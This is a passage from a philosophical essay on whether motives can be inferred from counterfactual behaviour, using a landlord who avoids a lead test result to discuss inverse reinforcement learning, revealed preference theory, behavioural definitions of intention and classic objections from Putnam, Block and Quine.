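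Ruth might be like this. Suppose reading the result has a value to her of −3 on the evening she reads it and 5 the next day, because she can then do something about the water. Reading it tonight is worth −3 + 5/2 = −0.5, so she doesn't. Reading it tomorrow is worth −3/2 + 5/3, or about 0.17, so she plans to do it then. The next evening she makes the same calculation and puts it off again.

This Ruth wants to know the result but plans badly. Another Ruth plans well, discounting consistently, but would rather not know, because she would gain only 2 from knowing, too little to make reading the result worthwhile. An email assistant should treat these two women very differently, but both leave the link closed every evening.

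A new environment could separate these two planners. Someone could ask Ruth on Monday whether she wants the result read out to her on Tuesday. The Ruth who keeps putting it off would accept, and the other would decline. But this test depends on knowing that Ruth has one of these two planners. Skalse and Abate conclude that, even within the family of planners they study, observing people who discount like this is generally not enough to work out which policy would be best for them.

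### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer if it knows nothing about the planner. To make the task otherwise as easy as possible, they assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation would add nothing. The learner has to find a planner *p* and a reward function R such that *p* produces exactly this behaviour when given R. They show that every possible reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the behaviour.

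Some of the pairs that fit are absurd.

| Name | Reward function | Planner | What it implies about Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Zero for everything | Produces Ruth's behaviour whatever the reward | She wants nothing |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever Ruth does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest immediate reward | She wants exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever Ruth does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest immediate reward | She hates everything she does, and always does it |

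(The indifferent planner has that name because it ignores the reward function. It has nothing to do with Ruth's possible indifference to the test result.)

Another pair of planner and reward function comes from reversing both parts of a sensible pair, in which Ruth wants not to know and plans well. Changing the sign of every number in her reward function makes her want to know. If her planner is also changed to pursue the opposite of whatever the reward function favours, the two reversals cancel out and her behaviour stays the same.

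The formula that Ruth's email system uses for noisy choices already allows for this, because a β of 1 with a *d* of −3 gives the same probabilities as a β of −1 with a *d* of 3. The system's designers ruled out the second possibility by assuming that β was positive, which they had good reason to do but didn't learn from Ruth's inbox.

Observing a person in more environments doesn't help if the planner is unknown. Amin and Singh's learner could eliminate a reward function that made a wrong prediction, because the planner was known to always choose the best option. Without that knowledge, the error could come from a wrong assumption about the planner instead. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also leaves the predictions unchanged in every environment, because the two reversals cancel out.

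Suppose the city phones Ruth and she opens the link. On one account, she had wanted to know the result all along, and the call made up for her bad planning. On the other, she had been competently avoiding it until the call pressured her into reading it. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same problem about manipulative advertising. A customer who buys the product may now want it, or the advertisement may have got them to act against what they still want.

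### Whether simplicity can decide

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function gives the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three pairs in the table come close to that minimum, since a few lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of them.

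A realistic account of Ruth would probably be longer, because it would have to specify what she wants, what she forgets and how strongly each of her biases affects her. A learner that preferred simplicity would therefore tend to conclude that she wants nothing, or that she wants to do exactly what she does.

A preference for simpler theories also does little to separate a realistic pair from its reverse, which needs only a couple of extra minus signs. In the usual version of this preference, each additional bit halves a theory's probability, so even a minus sign makes some difference. But reversing a pair twice restores the original, so reversal can't always make the description longer. Sometimes it will make the description shorter, and the pair with the shorter description needn't be the true one.

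Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are nearly as simple as possible if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that a realistic pair is longer, and give qualitative arguments for this.

Separating goals from planning often makes a description of behaviour shorter. When football teams change ends at half-time, nearly all the players' movements reverse, and the easiest way to describe the change is that each team now wants to score at the other end. This is a good reason to expect a learner to find some such division useful. But the division that gives the shortest description of Ruth's behaviour might not separate her wishes from her mistakes. If she has ignored every message from the city for ten years, "ignores the city" is a very short description that doesn't specify whether she does so by choice.

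### Assumptions that have to come from outside

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which nobody can deduce from observation alone. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be.

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. But the agreement is only partial. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which answer to a choice problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

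In Ruth's case, a learner might assume that someone who exclaims "I forgot!" and opens the email at once had wanted to know, or that someone who deletes three reminders in a row had not. It might also assume that people's wishes change more slowly than their beliefs. Each assumption rules out an enormous number of pairs of planner and goals. None of them follows from the behaviour, because the same behaviour could come from a planner that makes people say "I forgot!" when they are sorry to have been reminded.

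Modest assumptions are sometimes enough to infer people's preferences from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work on this problem in economics and machine learning, describes a system that learned drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16–24%. Both fields generally assume that people choose rationally, which seems close enough to the truth for driving, since few people regularly take a route they hate.

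Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore isn't a good reason to think that a machine can't learn what people want. The reversed planner, who acts to defeat her own goals, isn't a serious theory about Ruth. The theorem matters more when two explanations are both believable. Ruth might want to know but plan badly, or she might want not to know and plan well, and both are equally ordinary. A designer who assumes that people mostly do what they want has already chosen the second explanation.

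### Looking inside the agent

An observer who could see how someone reaches a decision might do better. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds both remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want the money and expect to win because the cards favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he has the tens because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

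Reading her decision procedure could show what she wants. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below 50%. The procedure would reveal her goal as long as the part named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning.

An investigator might have one of three kinds of access to an agent. Input-output access shows what the agent would do in any circumstances. Access to the internal algorithm also shows the steps that lead to each action, but the parts of the algorithm are unlabelled. Labelled access adds what each part does, for example that one holds beliefs, another holds preferences and a third selects actions.

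Many different algorithms produce the same behaviour, so observing behaviour does not settle which one a person uses, although simplicity is a reasonable guide. Even when the algorithm is known, its parts can be labelled in many ways. If two parts both feed into the choice of action, the first might be beliefs and the second preferences, or the other way round. An investigator could even label nearly the whole agent as the part that selects actions, which amounts to the indifferent planner again.

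People have a mixture of the first and third kinds of access to one another. They see what others do and already have labels to apply, so when a speaker freezes on stage, the audience recognises fear. A brain scan of Ruth would be closer to the second kind. It might show that a circuit becomes active whenever she sees the city's name, but someone would still have to decide whether to call that circuit dread, habit or a memory of her children.

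There may also be no part that we could correctly label "preferences". For example, a robot's program could contain four quantities, and what we call its preferences could be a function of all four that only the people watching the robot calculate, never the program. Even a perfect account of every part would then not include preferences.

One reply is that every description of a mechanism is somebody's model, including where it draws the line between the agent and its surroundings, so preferences depend on a model no more than anything else does. A quantity that only onlookers calculate can also be real. A country's unemployment rate rises and falls, for example, even though it isn't a property of any one worker. If Ruth's motive is like that, even someone who knew everything about her brain would also need to know what to calculate in order to identify it.

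## The view that a motive is a pattern of counterfactual behaviour

If an onlooker has to calculate Ruth's motive, the obvious thing to calculate is what she would do in every possible circumstance. Some philosophers and economists think that there is nothing more to a motive than this pattern. Their argument goes like this:

1. People posit motives in order to explain behaviour.
2. A difference in motive must therefore make a difference to behaviour in at least one possible circumstance.
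3. So two motives that would produce the same behaviour under every intervention are one motive described twice.

If the argument works, Carla and the sister who would behave as she does in every circumstance have the same motive, although their inner processes differ. Amin and Singh took a similar view of reward functions, calling a difference between two functions superficial if no environment could reveal it.

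On this view, Carla and Ben still have different motives even if the city's phoning policy never leads them to behave differently. The pattern includes what they would do in circumstances that never arise, such as a phone call about a flat where the owner pays.

### Dispositions and revealed preferences

A glass is brittle if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Analytical behaviourists thought that mental states were dispositions of this kind. On their view, saying that someone has a belief describes what they might do in various situations, not anything inside them. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, associate this position with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, among others.

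On this view, saying that Ruth dreads her result means that she would change the subject if her tenant mentioned the water, and that she would happily read the result for a flat where her children had never lived. Someone who knew all this would already know that she dreaded it, just as someone who knows that a glass would shatter if tapped already knows that it is brittle. This would explain how people recognise each other's motives without observing each other's minds, and how Ruth could be wrong about her own motive, since people often mispredict what they would do.

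In economics, the corresponding view is that preferences are patterns in people's choices. Its best-known recent defenders are Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for what they called "mindless economics". According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer held that only choices can test an economic theory, that a theory's content is only what it implies about choices, and that theories should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some quantity. The second claim is the closest to the numbered argument, because it means that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.

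Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data*, describe a dilemma that Gul and Pesendorfer pose for anyone who wants to use evidence other than choices. If two models predict different choices, then choices can decide between them, and if they predict the same choices, economists won't be interested in which is right. This may be sensible advice for someone forecasting how many landlords will open their emails, but a difference could still exist even if it doesn't interest economists.

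Dietrich and List defend the opposing view, mentalism, on which preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons. They accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists, for example, use pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. Dietrich and List also argue that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories are committed to, unless they have reason to doubt those theories. The best theories of economic decisions are committed to preferences and beliefs, so economists should provisionally accept that these exist.

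That is a good reply to anyone who thinks preferences are useful fictions. It is less effective against the view that motives are dispositions, because dispositions can also be real properties, like the brittleness of glass.

Dietrich and List's main example comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes big apples takes the medium one when the bowl holds a large, a medium and a small. If the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices, but either a rule of politeness or a desire for approval would explain them. Dietrich and List think that one explanation can be correct even when the choices fit several, because the explanations involve different experiences, predict different honest answers to "why?" and may predict different choices in other situations.

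A defender of the numbered argument can accept most of this, because answers to questions and choices in other settings are both behaviour. If the guest were alone with the bowl, someone seeking approval would take the large apple, while someone who was polite on principle might still leave it. The real disagreement is about whether two people's motives could feel different to them even if both people would do and say the same things in every possible situation.

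### Beliefs and explanations

Two further objections concern whether a preference can simply be a pattern of choices. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) discusses Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. Her choice alone suggests that she loves wasabi. To learn what she likes, an observer also has to know what she believed, so her preference can't simply be her choice.

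Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that economists can include beliefs in their descriptions of the options and still treat preferences as patterns of behaviour. On this view, Sam chose what she took to be avocado. This also helps with Ruth, because if she never noticed the link, she was never choosing whether to read her result. But as Beck reports, the philosopher Francesco Guala objects that behaviourists wanted to avoid psychological concepts, and beliefs are psychological.

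The other objection is that if preferring tea just means choosing tea, nobody can explain a choice of tea by citing a preference for it. This threatens the first premise, since we attribute motives in order to explain behaviour. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection relies on a mistaken account of explanation. On the unificationist account, an explanation can work by bringing many separate facts under one pattern. If Ruth also avoids her bank statements and her medical results, then saying that she avoids bad news helps explain her behaviour over the lead test, even without identifying a cause.

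Beck thinks we should learn more than this from a preference. He considers someone who drinks coffee on most days but tea before important meetings, to keep her nerves steady. An observer who saw her only on ordinary days could summarise every choice with "she prefers coffee". The summary would fit the record but be wrong about how she decides. For Beck, ascribing a preference is a claim about the process behind a person's choices, because it rules out any process that couldn't have produced all of them. His example is a good objection to equating preferences with the choices someone has actually made. It is a weaker objection to the counterfactual view, because her pattern already includes what she would drink before a meeting.

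The two sides may be closer than they seem. Dietrich and List are sympathetic to functionalism, which identifies a mental state by the role it plays, such as motivating action. Clarke (2020) argues in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* that functionalist hypotheses amount to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, a functionalist who says that Ruth really has a preference and a behaviourist who says that she has a disposition may be making the same claim.

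### Guaranteeing the outcome

None of this tells an observer how to find out what someone was trying to achieve. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a procedure. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to him and the risk and trouble of the fire subtract 1, so burning the garage is worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10 and Bob wouldn't burn it, so he intended to get the payout. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0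 and he would still burn it, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

Intermediate steps can be intended too. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it could skip that step if it were certain to have them anyway.

People often act for several reasons at once, so Ward and colleagues refine the definition. Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. None of these benefits alone would make her donate. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list, which she doesn't care about.

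Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 2 to her and the donation costs her 3, so donating is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If one of the benefits were guaranteed without a donation, keeping the money would be worth only 2 and she would still donate. If two were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 4 and she would keep it. So no single benefit passes the original test, but any two pass it together.

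Under the refined definition, an outcome is intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that would together make the alternative at least as good, and no smaller part of the set would be enough. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a set of two, so all three are intended. The newsletter isn't, because dropping it from a set never makes a difference. A tax deduction worth only a few pence wouldn't count either, even if Alice were glad to have it.

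In symbols, if the agent does *a* and could have done *a*′, the test for a set of outcomes *Y* is whether

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′, with the outcomes in *Y* fixed as *a* would have made them),

where EU is expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs. Those beliefs matter. A man who accidentally runs over a pedestrian doesn't intend to kill his uncle, even if he was on his way to murder his uncle and the pedestrian turns out to be him. It also follows that nobody intends an outcome that they believe would be the same whatever they did.

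An observer can't see the agent's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural definition. The observer guarantees a set of outcomes that the agent's action would have produced, then checks whether the agent acts differently. If it does, and if guaranteeing any smaller part of the set would not have changed its behaviour, the agent behaviourally intended those outcomes. Bob would not burn his garage if the payout were guaranteed, so he behaviourally intended the payout, and the observer doesn't need to know how much he values it to conclude this.

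Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree under two conditions. The agent must be "robustly optimal", meaning that it takes the best available option under every intervention, and it must choose an action over the alternative only if the action is strictly better.

Bob's case shows why the proof works. Guaranteeing the payout doesn't change the value of burning the garage, since burning it would have brought the payout anyway. If Bob switches to leaving it alone, and he always does what is best, then leaving it alone must now be at least as good as burning it, which is what the subjective definition requires. Conversely, if leaving the garage alone becomes at least as good, Bob will switch, either because it is better or because the second condition breaks the tie.

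### Applying the test to Ruth

Ruth leaves the link closed when she could open it. Suppose she is motivated by image concern, the money for new pipes is worth 3 to her, and thinking of herself as a fair landlord is worth 4. With the link closed, she has both, worth 7. If she opens it and the result is bad, she can pay and keep only her self-image, worth 4, or refuse and keep only the money, worth 3. If the city promised to pay, opening the link would be worth 7 even with a bad result, so she intends to keep the money. Opening it would also be worth 7 if her self-image were certain to survive reading a bad result and refusing to pay, so she also intends to protect her self-image.

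The city can guarantee the money, but no change in the environment alone can guarantee Ruth's good opinion of herself, which is an outcome inside her. Secrecy can protect her reputation, as Larson and Capra's folders did for their choosers, but she would still know what she had done. A letter telling her that landlords have no duty to replace old pipes might reassure her, or she might not believe it.

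An observer who can change only Ruth's surroundings therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. If she opens the link once the city offers to pay, the observer learns that she wanted to keep the money. But a landlord who didn't care about being fair, and stayed ignorant only because a court could make her pay once she knew, would open it too.

If Ruth's motive is dread, the outcome she intends is to be spared the pain of knowing, which is also inside her. To guarantee that a bad result wouldn't hurt, someone would have to change Ruth herself, for instance with a sedative. She can't be leaving the link unopened to protect her children from the lead, because she knows it is too late for that.

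If Ruth simply never noticed the link, she has no intended outcome at all. Someone could guarantee that she would keep her money, or that her feelings and her self-image would be safe, and she would still leave the link closed because she would still not have noticed it. A phone call would change her behaviour, but it wouldn't guarantee any of the outcomes of leaving the link closed, so her response wouldn't reveal an intention. (Inattention can also come from avoiding effort. Someone who finds the city's website too tedious to use does intend to save the effort, but not to remain ignorant.)

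An indifferent Ruth intends at most to save herself a click, and so do the kind Ruth, who has booked a plumber, and the callous one. The definition gives them the same intention because it applies to one action at a time. It would distinguish them if applied to the booking, which the kind Ruth made so that her tenant would have clean water.

Inattention still has a pattern of counterfactual behaviour, since an inattentive Ruth would respond to reminders. But that pattern includes no goal she was pursuing by leaving the link closed, so a general theory of motives as patterns has to cover more than intentions.

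### People who don't reconsider

The theorem assumes an agent that works out the best option again after every change, which people often don't do. If Ruth has ignored the city's emails for years, she may go on ignoring them out of habit after the city offers to pay. The behavioural test would then wrongly show that she had never been trying to save money. If she had only been inattentive, the test could wrongly show that she had been trying to save money, because news of the offer might remind her that she has an unread result.

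Caplin and Dean describe a simple way in which people can fail to reconsider. Someone looks through the options one at a time, keeps the best so far and stops at the first that is good enough. Their choices can depend on the order in which the options appear, even if their preferences never change. They also tend to stay with what they already have if they look at it first. Caplin and Dean show that if nobody can see the search, any record of final choices fits some version of this account, because someone who picks *y* when *x* was available may not have known about *x*.

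Caplin and Dean's solution is to record how a choice develops. In an experiment they were designing, participants could highlight their favourite lottery and change it as often as they liked. The computer would record the highlighted lottery at a random moment, so participants had a reason to keep their choice up to date. Someone who switches from *y* to *x* must have known about *y*, and so prefers *x*. If Ruth clicked the link and closed the page before it loaded, an observer could likewise rule out that she had overlooked the link.

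Ties are also a problem for the theorem. In the example with numbers, the city's offer makes opening the link worth 7, the same as leaving it closed. The second condition implies that Ruth will then open it. But few people click on a link merely because it has become harmless, so this condition is unrealistic too.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, under their behavioural definition, a very broad range of systems that adapt to changes could count as having intentions. They consider the definition more appropriate the closer a system is to a rational, utility-maximising agent. They also note that the observer's model of the situation has to match the agent's. If Ruth doesn't believe the city's promise to pay, for example, then nothing is guaranteed from her point of view.

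### Which interventions count

The second premise is that different motives lead to different behaviour in some possible circumstance. The strength of this claim depends on which circumstances count. If only changes that the city could make count, dread and image concern might lead Ruth to do the same thing in every case, and they would then be a single motive according to the argument. But it is hard to believe that they could become two motives again, without any change in Ruth, just because the city gained the power to offer something new.

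The premise is more plausible if any change to her surroundings counts, including changes to where her children grew up. But none of these changes can directly guarantee that she will feel no pain or that she will keep her good opinion of herself.

The interventions could also include changes inside a person, but the conclusion would then be much weaker. Removing Carla's image concern would make her start reading her results, but the same operation would not change the behaviour of her sister, whose avoidance comes from a different process. Almost any two inner processes would differ under some intervention of this kind, so two motives would hardly ever count as one. Motives would also no longer reduce to outward behaviour, because describing the interventions requires describing what is inside people.

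In its modest version, the counterfactual view holds that people learn about motives through counterfactual behaviour. The strong version adds that motives consist in such behaviour. Dietrich and List similarly distinguish restricting the evidence in economics to choices from denying that economists should take their theories' references to anything beyond choices at face value. They point out that someone can accept the restriction on evidence and still believe in mental states, and that the phrase "revealed preference" itself suggests that choices reveal something else. Schipper argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that standard economic theory already has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal.

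Ward and colleagues' theorem supports the modest version better than the strong one. It shows that under certain conditions an observer can infer an agent's subjective intentions from its behaviour. It doesn't show that intentions are nothing but behaviour, and its definition of subjective intention refers to beliefs and utilities. Someone who holds the strong version could reply that beliefs and utilities only summarise what the agent would do, but they would need a separate argument for this, because the theorem is true either way.

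The two versions also differ if no possible change in Ruth's circumstances would show whether she was protecting her self-image or sparing herself pain. On the modest version, she might still have had only one of these motives, although nobody could find out which. On the strong version, they would be the same motive.

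## Objections to identifying motives with counterfactual behaviour

Many philosophers find it absurd that dread and image concern could be one motive just because no change in Ruth's circumstances would separate them. Dread hurts, but a person can want to seem decent without hurting. The best-known argument of this kind is about pain that never shows in behaviour.

### Pain without pain behaviour

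Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, imagined a community of "super-spartans", adults who feel pain as badly as anyone but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. When asked, they admit in a pleasant voice that they are in agony and that hiding it takes great effort. Putnam then imagined "super-super-spartans", who suppress these admissions too and pretend not to know what pain is. One of them may be thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but he behaves just like someone who has never felt pain.

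Putnam argues that pain causes behaviour, and that causes aren't made out of their effects. Doctors first recognised polio by its symptoms. After they discovered the virus, they concluded that some patients with every symptom had never had polio. By "polio" they had meant whatever disease normally causes those symptoms, and a disease can occur without its usual symptoms. "Dread" could similarly mean the state that normally makes people avoid bad news. A landlord could then dread every result and still open each one as soon as it arrived, because her family thinks flinching is shameful.

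A defender of the strong version, on which motives consist in counterfactual behaviour, can reply that the super-super-spartans would scream if they stopped caring about disgrace. Putnam imagines converting a super-spartan, who then starts wincing and reports that his pains are no worse than before. So a change in what these people care about would make them behave differently from people who feel nothing.

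But it is a change in what they value. To describe it, the defender has to mention another motive, the fear of disgrace. If that motive is also a pattern of behaviour, the defender will have to mention further motives and beliefs to describe it. Putnam makes the same point about preferences in a note. Even if we know that a creature prefers A to B, we can't predict how it would behave in any circumstances unless we also know its other preferences and its beliefs. The defender therefore can't define motives one at a time by what people do in outward circumstances. At best, they can define a person's motives and beliefs together. Functionalists accept that, but it defeats the analytical behaviourists' hope of doing without inner states.

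Putnam also thought that investigators could discover the hidden pain by examining brains. A spike of activity that accompanies pain in ordinary people wouldn't prove much, since the super-super-spartans' brains might work differently. Stronger evidence would come from a simple code that turned certain brain waves into coherent English, if the English matched what ordinary people were thinking and the same code worked on the super-super-spartans. Sentences complaining of pain would be unlikely to appear by chance, and they would identify the activity as pain, which a scan showing only an active circuit would not. Putnam accepted that later evidence could overturn this conclusion, for instance if a second kind of wave decoded into gloating that the first kind had fooled everyone.

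### The same behaviour from a lookup table

Putnam's case shows at most that people can be in pain without behaving as if they are. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that behaves like a thinking being without thinking. A large team lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It answers each later remark in the same way, using the conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far.

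The machine would reply sensibly to anything anyone typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He credits any wit in its replies to the team, and compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block argues that the method isn't limited to typing, because an intelligent being could have senses that register only a finite number of patterns in a given time. So someone could in principle build a robot with a table of what Carla would do after every possible history of sights and sounds. The robot would leave test results unread exactly when she would. If motives consist in counterfactual behaviour, the robot has Carla's image concern, even though it only looks up entries in a table.

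Block thinks some inner differences don't matter. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms. So he could accept that Carla's sister has the same motive as Carla despite her different inner process. His argument requires only that *some* ways of producing behaviour don't involve a mind.

A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If so, its behaviour doesn't match a thinker's, and the machine isn't a counterexample.

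The defender can also allow interventions inside Carla and the robot. Changing one entry in the robot's table would change only what it does after one exact history, whereas making Carla care less about her image would change what she does in thousands of situations, including many that nobody has thought of. This distinguishes Carla from the robot, but only through changes inside them, so the strong version still fails.

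The table would also be impossibly large. If the person typing could choose from 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the table would need 10⁶⁰ branches, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Block's machine is a good objection to defining the mind in terms of behaviour, but it gives no reason to suspect that any actual landlord produces answers by looking them up in a table.

### A motive in reserve

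The next objection applies to ordinary people. Suppose that in March, Ruth sees the city's email, feels dread and closes her inbox without thinking about the cost of pipes. If she hadn't felt dread, she would have thought about the bill, and image concern would have kept her from opening the link. Her actual motive is dread, with image concern only as a backup.

The table shows what she would do if the news were painless to her, and what she would do if the city paid for any pipes.

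| Ruth's motives | No change | News painless | City pays | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread alone | Avoids | Opens | Avoids | Opens |
| Image concern alone | Avoids | Avoids | Opens | Opens |
| Dread, with image concern in reserve | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Opens |
| Image concern, with dread in reserve | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Opens |
| Both active, each strong enough | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Opens |

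The last three rows are the same, though different motives actually kept the link closed. In all three, neither change alone makes Ruth open the link but both together do, so Ward and colleagues' behavioural test for intentions implies that she intended both to spare herself pain and to keep her money. That is right for the last row but wrong for the Ruth who never thought about the money.

Harry Frankfurt used a similar structure in 1969 to argue about moral responsibility. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to force him if he shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never has to act. Jones would have done the same thing whatever he had been inclined to decide, but this has nothing to do with why he did it. Donald Davidson had made the related point in 1963 that someone can have a reason for an action and perform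 it without doing it *for* that reason. He thought a person acts for a reason only if the reason causes the action.

More precise interventions can help here. Let *D* be 1 if Ruth feels dread, *U* be 1 if she feels an urge to close the inbox, *T* be 1 if she thinks about the bill, and *A* be 1 if she leaves the link closed. For the Ruth with image concern in reserve,

*U* ← *D*

*T* ← 1 − *D*

*A* ← 1 if *U* = 1 or *T* = 1, and otherwise 0.

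When dread is Ruth's active motive, removing it doesn't change what she does, because she then thinks about the bill. But the two Ruths would behave differently if someone blocked only the urge, which is do(*U* = 0). The first Ruth's dread would still keep her from thinking about the bill, so neither motive would stop her and she would open the link. The other Ruth, whose image concern is active and whose dread is in reserve, thinks about the bill first and never feels dread. She has no urge to block, so she would still leave the link closed.

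This works because the dread had already switched off the other motive before the urge arose. If Ruth would think of the bill as soon as she was about to click, then blocking the urge would trigger that other motive, and she still wouldn't open the link. An investigator would also have to keep the thought of the bill from occurring, because it didn't occur in March. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causes around this idea of holding some factors at their actual values. But the investigator then has to know what Ruth was thinking in March, as well as what she would do under various changes.

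Finer interventions therefore preserve a link between motives and counterfactual behaviour, but not the strong version of it, because the city can't block an urge or hold a thought fixed.

### Dispositions that disappear when tested

Even a simple motive can fail to show up in a test. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin imagined attaching a device to a dead wire that would make it live whenever a conductor touched it. Current would flow if a conductor touched this wire, which is supposed to be what "live" means, but the wire is dead. The device can also be set to make a live wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. Other philosophers have discussed dispositions that survive the test but are masked, like the fragility of a glass packed so well that it wouldn't break if dropped.

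An intervention meant to reveal a motive can remove that motive or add another that hides it. Suppose Ruth dreads her result, and a well-meaning official offers to sit with her while she reads it. His company might calm her, removing the dread that his offer was meant to detect. Or she might dread the result as much as ever but open it because she doesn't want a stranger to see her flinch. In both cases she would open it, and he would wrongly conclude that she hadn't dreaded it.

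A partial answer is to vary the tests. Ruth's pattern includes what she would do alone, by post and in company, and few masks would work in all three situations. The super-super-spartans are the extreme case, in which the mask works in every situation. David Lewis proposed a repair for Martin's cases in 1997. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has some inner property that would help produce the response if the thing kept that property throughout the test. This gives the right answer about the wires, and about the case in which company calms Ruth, but it again defines a disposition partly by a thing's inner properties.

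### Whether credit depends on what someone would have done

Philosophers have disagreed about how much unused motives matter to moral worth, the credit someone deserves for doing the right thing. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who gives children the correct change because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Most people think he deserves little moral credit. A natural explanation is that he would cheat the children if it paid.

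In 1979 Richard Henson described two standards that one might find in Kant. On the first, an action has moral worth only if the person acted from duty alone. On the second, other motives may be present as long as the sense of duty would have been enough without them. Because the second standard depends on what the person would have done, it gives credit to someone whose sense of duty was strong but never needed, because other motives produced the action.

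Julia Markovits argued in 2010 that what a person would have done in other circumstances doesn't determine how much credit they deserve for what they did. She describes a man devoted to his dog who risks his life to rescue strangers, but wouldn't have attempted the rescue if his dog had needed him at the time. This is strange, but it doesn't seem to make the rescue less praiseworthy, because he acted for the right reasons. If she is right, counterfactual behaviour is evidence about a person's reasons, but the credit depends on the reasons themselves.

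The disagreement is easier to handle if we separate judging the action from judging the person. If Ruth's tenant resents what she did in March, it matters to him that she was frightened and never thought about the money. If he is deciding whether to trust her with the next problem in the flat, he has good reason to care about her concern for her image. It didn't drive her in March, but it could next time, when the news may not frighten her.

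### Whether there is a fact to find

Each objection so far has been that the strong version misses Ruth's actual motive, which assumes that she had a particular one. W. V. Quine's work suggests a more radical worry. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean *rabbit*, *undetached part of a rabbit*, or *brief stage in the life of a rabbit*. Pointing won't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Asking won't settle it either, because the questions need translating too, and the linguist can keep any of the three meanings by adjusting the translations of other words. Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could fit everything speakers were disposed to say, and that there would then be no fact about which manual was right.

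Davidson extended the problem to beliefs and desires. An interpreter has to work out what people mean, believe and want all at once, and a different answer about one can be offset by a different answer about another. The pairs of planner and reward function raise a similar problem in formal terms. Davidson thought interpreters couldn't begin without assuming that people are mostly rational and mostly right about the world. He wasn't alarmed that more than one interpretation would still fit, and compared the choice between them to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

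That comparison suits some cases better than others. Whether we describe Ruth as avoiding pain or as preserving her calm may be only a choice of scale. But dread alone and image concern alone are different motives, because her response to an offer of payment from the city would depend on which one she had. Quine and Davidson give no reason to think that those two descriptions are equally good. Indeterminacy is a serious possibility only for descriptions that fit the whole pattern equally well, and a defender of the strong version can say that Ruth's motive is whatever those descriptions have in common.

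Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) goes further, arguing that beliefs and desires are real in the way a pattern in noisy data is real. Someone who spots the pattern can describe the data more briefly than by listing every point, though with some errors. Suppose that "Ruth avoids bad news" correctly predicts what she does with 90 letters out of 100, and that "Ruth avoids anything that might cost her money" also gets 90 right but is wrong about a different ten. Dennett accepts that two such interpretations could even predict different future behaviour, with no deeper fact to settle which one gives her real motive. On this view, a motive is a useful summary of behaviour, and a person may have more than one.

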